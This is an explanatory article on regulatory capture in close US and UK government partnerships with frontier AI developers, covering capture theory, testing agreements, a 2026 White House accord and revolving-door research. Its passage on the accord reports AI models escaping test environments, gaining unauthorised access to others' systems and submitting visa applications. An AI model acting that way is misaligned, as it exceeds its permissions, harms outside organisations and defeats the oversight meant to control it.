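# Regulatory capture in close state partnerships with frontier AI developers

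## What is regulatory capture, and why might partnership invite it?

Regulatory capture is the repeated or lasting steering of regulation, or its enforcement, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Scholars developed the idea by studying American railway, airline and utility commissions, and commentators applied it to bank supervisors after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. It now comes up in arguments about frontier AI developers, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments buy from these companies, test their models, promote them abroad and write rules for them. A state that does several of these things at once with the same privately owned developer is in a close partnership with it, and the worry is that officials will end up serving the company instead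 of the public.

Suppose a commerce ministry signs a contract for a developer's newest model and gives it to 40,000 civil servants. In June, a testing team in the same ministry finds that the model, under persistent questioning, will explain a step in making a dangerous pathogen. In September, the minister travels abroad with the developer's chief executive and urges allied governments to buy the model. The team's report comes out in October with the pathogen finding in an annex and a summary that describes the safeguards as sound and improving. The ministry then renews the contract. As far as anyone knows, no official took a bribe, and every official involved would sincerely say that the country is better off with a strong AI industry. Whether this is capture depends on the definition of the word and on some facts that the story leaves out.

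### Where the idea comes from

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission enforcing the Act satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that with age the commissioners would lean more and more to the "business and railroad view of things". Marver Bernstein, a Princeton political scientist, drew on this letter in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, which argued that agencies go through a life cycle. Public anger leads to the creation of an agency, often after decades of agitation. Its young staff are zealous but inexperienced, and they face an industry with better lawyers. Then the public loses interest, and in middle age the agency, left to deal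 with the firms alone, relies on precedent and quietly accommodates them. In old age it protects the industry's existing arrangements until a scandal starts the cycle again.

Bernstein soon grew more careful, observing in the 1961 article *The Regulatory Process* that the claim of capture had gained credence "partly by repetition" and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of how an industry affected its regulator. Half a century later, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) made a similar complaint about the Olney letter, which records one interested lawyer's prediction and is not direct evidence that the commissioners later behaved that way.

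On the life-cycle account, agencies start well and go bad, but the Chicago economist George Stigler doubted in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that they start well. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has a power that no firm has, the power to coerce, and an industry can use it to obtain cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, and official price-fixing. Firms usually prefer barriers against rivals over subsidies, since every newcomer would claim a share of the cash. In return, the industry provides political parties with votes and money. It is willing to do so because it has a great deal at stake, while each voter loses only a little from any one measure and has no reason to study it.

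Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. In one test, he found that American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads ran longer hauls, on which they faced less competition from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that public-spirited legislators could have produced the same pattern, because long hauls were typical of thinly settled states, where heavy trucks endangered fewer people. They add that the American deregulation of airlines, trucking and natural gas, which began within a decade of the article, was hard to reconcile with a theory in which industries keep their protective rules. Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition, had by then amended the theory to say that a rational regulator seeks support from consumers as well as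 firms and gives the industry only part of what it wants.

One part of the theory holds up despite these objections. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's point that rules which do good on balance can still protect large firms from small ones. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established drugmaker can afford it far more easily than a small innovator. A costly duty to test frontier models could likewise both protect the public and benefit the biggest developers, so a large company's support is weak evidence for or against a rule.

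*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews economists' models and evidence, including a model in which a supervisor colludes with a firm to keep information from the legislature. It distinguishes two senses of capture. In the broad sense, special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from taxes to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency meant to control it. The ministry in the invented case issues no licences and sets no prices, so there is hardly anything to capture in the narrow sense, but its purchases, test reports and diplomacy could all be captured in the broad sense. The broad sense fits AI better because much of the state's influence over developers comes through contracts, tests and voluntary commitments.

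Officials' decisions depend on more than votes and money. James Kwak, a law professor, uses the term cultural capture for cases where officials come to see the world as the industry does, without bribes or promises. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways this happens. Officials trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and are more open to people they meet socially. Psychologists have found the group effect even when the groups are arbitrary. In one experiment, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, and punished their own members less. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution. A company executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he had mistaken for one of the visitors,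 and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part was telling it from "plain old ideology", and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that every regulatory decision has more causes than are needed to explain it. The claim in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a survey of the subject, that cultural capture is the dominant kind in the most developed economies is therefore hard to accept, since nobody has measured it well enough to support that. Kwak argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that firms with money at stake will cultivate officials whether or not scholars can measure the effect, and that rules guarding only against self-interest leave them free to do it.

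### What an observer must show

Carpenter and Moss wrote their book because they thought people cried capture too easily. Somebody gains from every regulation, so a search for the winners always succeeds, and a motive is about as good as evidence that a son quarrelled with his father shortly before the father's murder. In their view anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. A benchmark: an account of the public interest definite enough that argument or evidence could prove it wrong.
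2. A shift: rules or enforcement moved away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wanted.
3. A cause: the industry acted, and meant to bring the shift about, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

The benchmark is the contentious part. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical notice of the book in New Rambler Review, rightly puts quotation marks around the "the" in "the public interest", since people disagree about what that interest is. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between the settled wishes of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economists, but ask anyone alleging capture to choose one and defend it. Kwak adds that the benchmark has to be the public interest as officials could have known it at the time, because luck affects how policies turn out.

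Writers disagree about whether proving capture requires proving that industry caused it. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, drawing on years of advising utility commissions, calls capture "neither corruption nor control" and locates it in the regulator's attitude. A captured official yields to an argument because of who is making it, not because of its merits. On this view one can diagnose capture from the agency's conduct alone. The signs include an agency without priorities of its own that spends its days on companies' petitions, and officials who assume that what is good for the company is good for the country. Carpenter and Moss would treat these signs as grounds for suspicion but not proof, because their test also requires evidence of the industry's part. They admit that this stricter test will miss some cases. The Civil Aeronautics Board let no new trunk airline start in more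 than thirty years, and they still find the airlines' part in this hard to prove. But if attitude alone were enough, nearly every official who is enthusiastic about AI would count as captured, and enthusiasm is common among people who have no dealings with the companies. The stricter test is better, though failing to prove capture is far from proving independence.

It also separates capture from four things that look like it from outside. Take the softened report again.

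If the developer paid the head of the testing team to move the finding to the annex, that would be bribery. Hempling excludes bribery from the definition of capture, whereas Carpenter and Moss accept any mechanism as long as the effect recurs. A single payment for one report is not capture on either view, because capture is a lasting bias in what an agency does.

Perhaps the officials weighed the finding and honestly judged it minor. Firms and regulators sometimes want the same thing, and Bernstein remarked that no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. The test is how the ministry treats a developer with which it has no contract. If the same weakness in a rival's model went into the summary in bold type, honest agreement is a poor explanation.

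A vague report from a government testing team may be a sign of incapacity rather than capture. A team with three weeks, four people and no access to the model's inner workings may write vaguely because it knows little. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* argues that American agencies can be ineffective even when their staff are committed to the public interest, because Congress, presidents and courts have imposed dozens of procedural requirements on them. Industry can still be responsible for the incapacity if its lobbyists kept the budget small, but the evidence of capture would then be in the legislature rather than in the testing team's files.

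The last possibility is that the minister wanted good news before a summit and the developer never asked for anything. This is politicisation, the bending of oversight to serve officeholders. Stigler allowed for something similar when he remarked that the state may single an industry out for "alien purposes". One sign of politicisation is that a company's treatment changes with its standing in the minister's office, so that regulators apply the same tests more harshly to a firm that has fallen out of favour.

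Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. Stigler worried about rules that shut out rivals, but Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture has caused most of the concern in recent decades.

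This distinction matters for a popular argument against AI-specific law. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies will shape any rules written for AI, that such rules will entrench them, and that courts should instead deal with AI through general law such as tort, contract and fraud. It is plausible that the companies will shape the rules, but the conclusion follows only if the capture would be strong and would take the form of barriers to entry. If capture is more likely to produce a testing body that goes easy on the companies it tests, fewer rules would give those companies what they wanted, and the remedy is a better testing body.

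### The state's roles, and why they collide

A state can have five kinds of relationship with a frontier AI developer. The risk of capture depends on what officials stand to lose in each one when a test goes badly.

| Role | What the state does | What a bad test result costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys models for ministries and armed forces | Disruption to work that already depends on the model |
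| Tester | Looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Goodwill, and perhaps access to the next model |
| Promoter | Backs the developer with investors and foreign governments | Exports, and the reputation of whoever vouched for it |
| Host of computing | Provides land, power, permits or machines | Idle sites and wasted public money |
| Rule-maker | Writes and enforces the developer's duties | A decision it must defend, perhaps in court |

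A state that only tested and made rules would still have reasons to go easy on a developer, but it could publish a bad result without hurting its own projects. Each further role gives another department something to lose, and that department's minister sits in the same cabinet as the minister responsible for testing. The developer then need not lobby very hard, because parts of the government will argue on its behalf. This also makes capture harder to establish, because the third item in the test is action by the industry, which becomes hard to separate from the state's own motives.

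Lawyers and historians call the sharpest version a dual mandate, when one agency has the legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The usual advice is to separate the two duties. Bernstein thought the separation was less clean than reformers supposed, because a rule that restrains one firm promotes its competitors. Bernstein also observed that the line between regulation and promotion may blur or vanish when a technology is new, untested and changing fast, as frontier AI is now. The example in 1961 was the Atomic Energy Commission, where Bernstein saw "a close identity of interest" between the agency's idea of the public good and the firms' business.

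Partnership can also help oversight. A customer sees how a model behaves in daily use and can write safety terms into the contract, and a tester whom the developer trusts may get to see a model before its release. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, even treats capture itself as a very close relationship that need not be bad. Advocates of tripartism would keep the closeness but give public interest groups the same information and standing as the regulator and the firm. The case against partnership therefore has to show how an ordinary conflict of interest becomes a lasting bias toward the company, which might happen in four ways. Staff move between the agency and the company, taking their friendships, habits and hopes of a next job with them. Officials depend on the company's expertise, because its engineers know things about the model that an overseer needs and cannot easily find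 out. Both sides come to see the country as in a race, above all with China, so that a strict or slow test seems to help the rival. And secrecy around military and intelligence work keeps legislators, journalists and outside researchers from seeing the evidence they would need to judge whether the agency favors the company.

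## What ties join governments and frontier AI developers today?

As of December 2026, the United States government has all five roles, from customer to rule-maker, with several of the same companies. Very little of this is based on law, and a company could leave the testing agreements or the White House Accord without breaking any federal statute. Purchase contracts and the laws of three states impose firmer obligations.

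### Testing

The American testing unit is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use the administration's term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

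Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so testing without them can measure how much the model would help someone who found a way around the refusals.

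The terms of these partnerships have changed with the administration. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the earlier partnerships as renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Those directives also make CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, so the officials who look for weaknesses in a model are also responsible for helping its developer deal with Washington. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continue under "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do and is usually not enforceable in court, so in practice the developer decides whether the testers get its next model.

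The day before the May announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering requiring government clearance for new models before release. Instead, an executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework was confidential when a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the president on 9 September asking for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Commerce Department manages the reviews. By early October it had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources in Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

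Britain's equivalent is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Developers also give it access to their models voluntarily, an arrangement that dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. The British government later signed broader memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are not legally binding, and they mix the state's roles more openly than the American agreements do. In OpenAI's memorandum, for instance, the two sides agreed to look for uses of the company's models in public services, explore investment in British data centres, and share technical information with UK AISI.

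### Buying and hosting

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Actual spending can be far lower, so these limits are a better guide to how the relationships began than to their size today. OpenAI's award was for prototypes for both combat and office work, which the Pentagon expected to end in July 2026. The Pentagon has since designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

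Civilian agencies, by contrast, started with introductory prices. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that agencies could buy the business versions of chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for a dollar or less per agency. OpenAI's offer lasted a year, after which an agency that wanted to keep the product would have to negotiate a new price.

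Contracts of this kind bind a developer as a supplier. The government can insist on delivery, refuse payment or end the purchase, but a chatbot subscription gives it no say over how the company trains its next model unless the contract includes such a term.

The Energy Department is both a host and a research partner to the companies. It runs the national laboratories, which own some of the world's largest supercomputers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. That October the department announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle to build Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

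A wider programme, the Genesis Mission, began with an executive order in November 2025 and is meant to speed up scientific research with AI and share government data sets with universities and companies. At the first official meeting on the order, a month later, 24 companies signed memoranda of understanding with the administration, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. Anthropic and xAI were represented at the meeting. Energy secretary Chris Wright and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, attended for the government. Kratsios now also attends the meetings where officials discuss the companies' safety commitments.

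### The White House Accord

Those commitments date from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a series of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

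Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which his company SpaceX now owns. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord and the testing agreements therefore cover different sets of companies. Microsoft agreed in May to let the government test its models but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies in the testing announcements of 2024 and May 2026.

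The accord fits on one page. Each company promises to set up four layers of "controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length. The signatories set no dates in September, but administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives these dates in the White House's words.

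| Layer | What each company undertook in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking or other unintended access to systems | Announce a plan for the controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
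| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The December dates are for setting things up. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only to "aim" to meet the date for the board meeting. The minimum standards due in January are internal. Each company hires its own auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The reports do not go to the government or the public under any of the four layers, and CAISSI has no part in any of them.

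At the same December meeting, the officials and the companies jointly repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, carries no penalties and cannot be enforced in court. Trump called it "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he also compared it to a constitution and described it as "a form of protection". He took questions for about half an hour on the White House driveway, with the chief executives standing behind him, and repeated his support for building data centres rapidly. The government was therefore promoting the industry and, in a loose sense, making rules for it at the same event.

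The accord's signatories accept that it may make sense over time to turn its four layers into laws or regulations, and they commit to carrying them out whether or not the government requires it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who has campaigned for a slower pace of development, calls the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility and credited the president.

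Some officials think the accord has more force than it appears to. They include Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the administration's AI task force. These officials believe that outside audits and direct reporting to boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight, Curi reports. Presumably, directors who receive a bad audit but let the company tell investors that all is well expose themselves and the company to lawsuits. This would work best on companies with publicly traded shares, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. It directly protects investors, who may not care about the same failures as the public.

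Three state laws bind the largest developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York require published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The accord's auditors should be at work about a year earlier, but only because the companies have agreed to hire them.

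### The task force

The Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders Trump named at the beginning of October, looks after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority or budget of its own, so its decisions can take effect only through agencies that have powers or with the companies' consent. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

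The White House AI task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. That period began on 15 October, when the members held their first official meeting and adopted a charter, so it ends around 12 February 2027. They also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". Press reports before the task force first met, among them Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), said that one of its aims was to prevent excessive regulation.

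According to the White House, the members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how they divided up some work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. His department buys from some of the companies that will send these warnings. That week the leaders also told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Their first case was a model Anthropic had been testing, which had submitted visa applications.

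Through the FTC, Ferguson can demand documents from companies and go to court if they refuse, which the force as a whole cannot do. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Ferguson was present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, so one of the officials who coordinate with the two companies is also investigating them.

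The administration is divided over how much oversight it wants, and the force includes people from both camps. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Michael are wary of it because they fear that new rules or slower development would reduce competition among the frontier companies. Clayton's task is to hold the group together, much as the director of national intelligence does with the intelligence agencies.

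In the interview with Curi, Kupor downplayed the split, saying that nobody in the administration disagrees with the president that "we need to win". Kupor argued that a fixed set of rules would be out of date almost immediately, but suggested that one possible outcome of the 120 days is that several existing federal agencies will each regulate a part of AI.

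## Does the revolving door weaken oversight?

Kupor came to government from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he was a managing partner. Some officials who test frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and some former officials now work for those companies. The revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees or buys from. Economists have two rival accounts of how it affects regulators.

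On one account, officials who hope for a better-paid job in the industry go easy on firms that might hire them. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that this needs no explicit agreement, because firms and officials can work out from past behaviour and industry custom how leniency is likely to be rewarded. A bribe does require an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose.

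On the other account, firms hire former officials for their skill. Officials can best show that skill by enforcing the rules well, so the prospect of leaving makes them work harder. A variant holds that officials will favour complicated rules, since firms pay more for people who understand them. The public would then suffer from needless complexity even though the regulator was not lax.

Both accounts concern people who may leave government. People who join it from industry bring knowledge that an agency would struggle to develop itself, and perhaps old loyalties too.

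### What officials' careers reveal

Evidence on bank regulators favours the second account, though only loosely. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former staff of the Federal Reserve and other federal and state bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared staff movements with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict, but more left. Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve". It tracks flows of people, so it could miss an examiner who spared a future employer in a year when the agency was strict overall. They also found that better-educated regulators left sooner and that agencies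 were finding it harder to keep people. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, against 64% of those who started two decades later.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, got closer to individual decisions. They traced 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. To measure toughness, the researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. Lawyers who went on to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. When the researchers compared a future employer at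 the 75th percentile of SEC specialisation with one at the median, the damages were 28% higher, and the chief executive was somewhat more likely to face charges.

On some measures, however, lawyers bound for specialist firms were weaker enforcers if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or if the firm already employed many SEC alumni. The study also could not detect lawyers who dropped cases as a favour, because the SEC does not release data on people it investigated and decided not to charge.

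The best evidence of leniency toward future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where junior examiners make many decisions with little supervision. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiner who decided each one and the firm, usually a law firm, that filed it. They used public lists of patent practitioners to find where examiners later worked. The office assigns applications roughly at random within its specialist units, so examiners could not pick out the easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing the same examiner's decisions on different firms.

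Tabakovic and Wollmann checked whether patent examiners' leniency followed the prospect of a job, because an examiner might simply like a firm, approve its applications and later join it without any thought of a reward. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might well have applied. The effect weakened in recessions, when firms were hiring few examiners. Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they tended to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favoured patents were also worse, with 21–27% fewer citations from later patents.

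Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but they face a similar temptation because they rate the debt of firms that may hire them. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. They found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before moving, but found no inflation for the other firms those analysts rated. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

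These findings conflict less than they seem to. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found both diligence and favouritism among 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. Prestigious investment banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of comparable colleagues. Kempf also estimated that a better chance of such a job made analysts considerably more accurate. General optimism did not improve analysts' job prospects, but optimism about a particular bank's deals made a job at that bank more likely. Studies that compare officials who leave with officials who stay, as the bank and SEC studies do, will mostly pick up diligence, while favouritism appears when researchers compare how one official treats different firms.

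The results also depend on which decisions the researchers count. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, used the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021. US law bars senior staff who earn above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their old agency about its business for a year after they leave. In 33 agencies, unusually many employees earned just under the threshold, and employees accepted fewer promotions as they neared it. SEC staff were exempt until 2013 and began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014. SEC lawyers who were already above it, and whose outside job prospects the rule had just narrowed, then became more active in enforcement.

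These two studies of the SEC seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things. DeHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed after the SEC had filed a case, whereas Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured enforcement activity more broadly, which falls when officials let matters drop. An ambitious lawyer could win a big public case and still avoid opening an awkward one.

A tester of AI models is in much the same position. Developers want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, so a tester who wants such a job has good reason to look hard. But when writing the report, the tester may be tempted to put a flaw in the annex instead of the summary, especially when the model belongs to the developer they hope to join.

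Most of this research concerns people leaving government, but many of the AI officials came from industry. The closest match is work on the SEC staff who review companies' financial statements, which one of the researchers summarises in Toynbee (*When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*). A reviewer who used to work for the accounting firm Deloitte is less likely to detect an error in the statements of a company that Deloitte audits. The reviewer has no money at stake and no continuing relationship with the firm, so this looks like the group loyalty that Kwak described as a source of cultural capture. The bias fades over several years as the reviewer settles into the agency.

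deHaan and colleagues found no overall difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. But theirs was a small sample, and an overall comparison can miss a soft spot for one former employer.

### The Pentagon and Boeing

Defence has the longest official record of the revolving door. Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to count former Pentagon officials at large contractors. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched the personnel records of everyone who had left the department between 2014 and 2019 with tax data and the contractors' staff lists. In 2019, 14 major contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials, out of about 100,000 who had left. Only 102 of them had been generals, admirals or senior civilians, according to *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense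 Contractors, Report Finds* (2021). The rest had helped run purchasing programmes.

An earlier GAO survey, using 2006 data, found 2,435 such officials at 52 contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that at least 422 of them could have been working on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen themselves. The two surveys cover different sets of companies, so they do not show a trend. They also do not show wrongdoing, and GAO notes that the Pentagon benefits when contractors employ people who understand how it works.

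The Druyun affair shows what can go wrong. In 2002 Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top career procurement official, was overseeing talks to lease 100 aerial refuelling tankers from Boeing for about $20 billion. In 2000 she had asked Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, to help find jobs for her daughter and her daughter's boyfriend, and Boeing hired them both. These details, and most of what follows, come from the statement of facts that the Department of Justice (2004) published when Sears pleaded guilty.

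In August 2002 Druyun told Sears that she was thinking of retiring but could not discuss a job until she had finished some Boeing business. Her daughter then e-mailed Sears the terms her mother wanted, adding that Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main rival, was also recruiting her. Druyun had formally withdrawn from Air Force matters involving Lockheed, but she kept handling Boeing's. In early October Boeing's senior executives discussed what to offer her, partly to keep her away from Lockheed. They chose a post in missile defence because it lay outside Air Force procurement and so would avoid a conflict of interest after she retired.

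On 16 October Druyun verbally accepted a job at Lockheed. The next day she met Sears alone in a conference room at Orlando airport. She told him that she had not withdrawn from Boeing matters and that they should not be discussing a job, but they went on to discuss one, including the salary and signing bonus. They also talked about problems with the F-22 fighter, on which Boeing was a subcontractor. Sears told other Boeing executives that he had held a "non-meeting". On 22 October Druyun took part in a Pentagon meeting about a fair price for the tankers. She turned Boeing down at the end of the month, in part because she had done so much work on its programmes, but Sears kept trying. On 5 November she withdrew from Boeing matters and met him again. She retired ten days later and started at Boeing in January.

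Press reports about the hiring appeared in the summer of 2003, and Boeing brought in outside lawyers to investigate. Druyun e-mailed Sears the account she meant to give them, which left out their meeting in Orlando. Boeing dismissed Sears that November. Both pleaded guilty, and judges sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison and Sears to four. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004), Druyun had lied to government investigators in two interviews and only later admitted that she had favoured Boeing.

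Her favours to Boeing went beyond the tankers. She admitted that the company might not have won a $4 billion contract to upgrade transport aircraft if it had not been helping her daughter's boyfriend, according to Fox News' *Former Air Force Official Gets 9 Months in Boeing Contract Conspiracy*. She also gave Boeing an inflated $100 million deal on NATO radar aircraft at about the time she persuaded it not to fire her daughter for poor work. Congress blocked the tanker lease. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle the government's claims, though the sum also covered its misuse of Lockheed's documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006).

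The Druyun case was closer to bribery than to capture, since it depended on one official and a series of favours, but it shows where the usual safeguards are weak. Boeing had designed the new job to avoid a conflict after Druyun left, but she did the damage while still in office. The duty to withdraw depended on her own honesty, and she withdrew from matters involving Lockheed but not Boeing. Her colleagues noticed so little that many wrote to the court in her support. CorpWatch's *Ex-Boeing Finance Chief Gets Four Months in Prison* quotes prosecutors as saying that Boeing's executives seemed to treat the job talks as "business as usual". The case against her rested heavily on e-mails, and an official who merely hoped for a job would leave no such evidence.

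### Who has moved between AI companies and government

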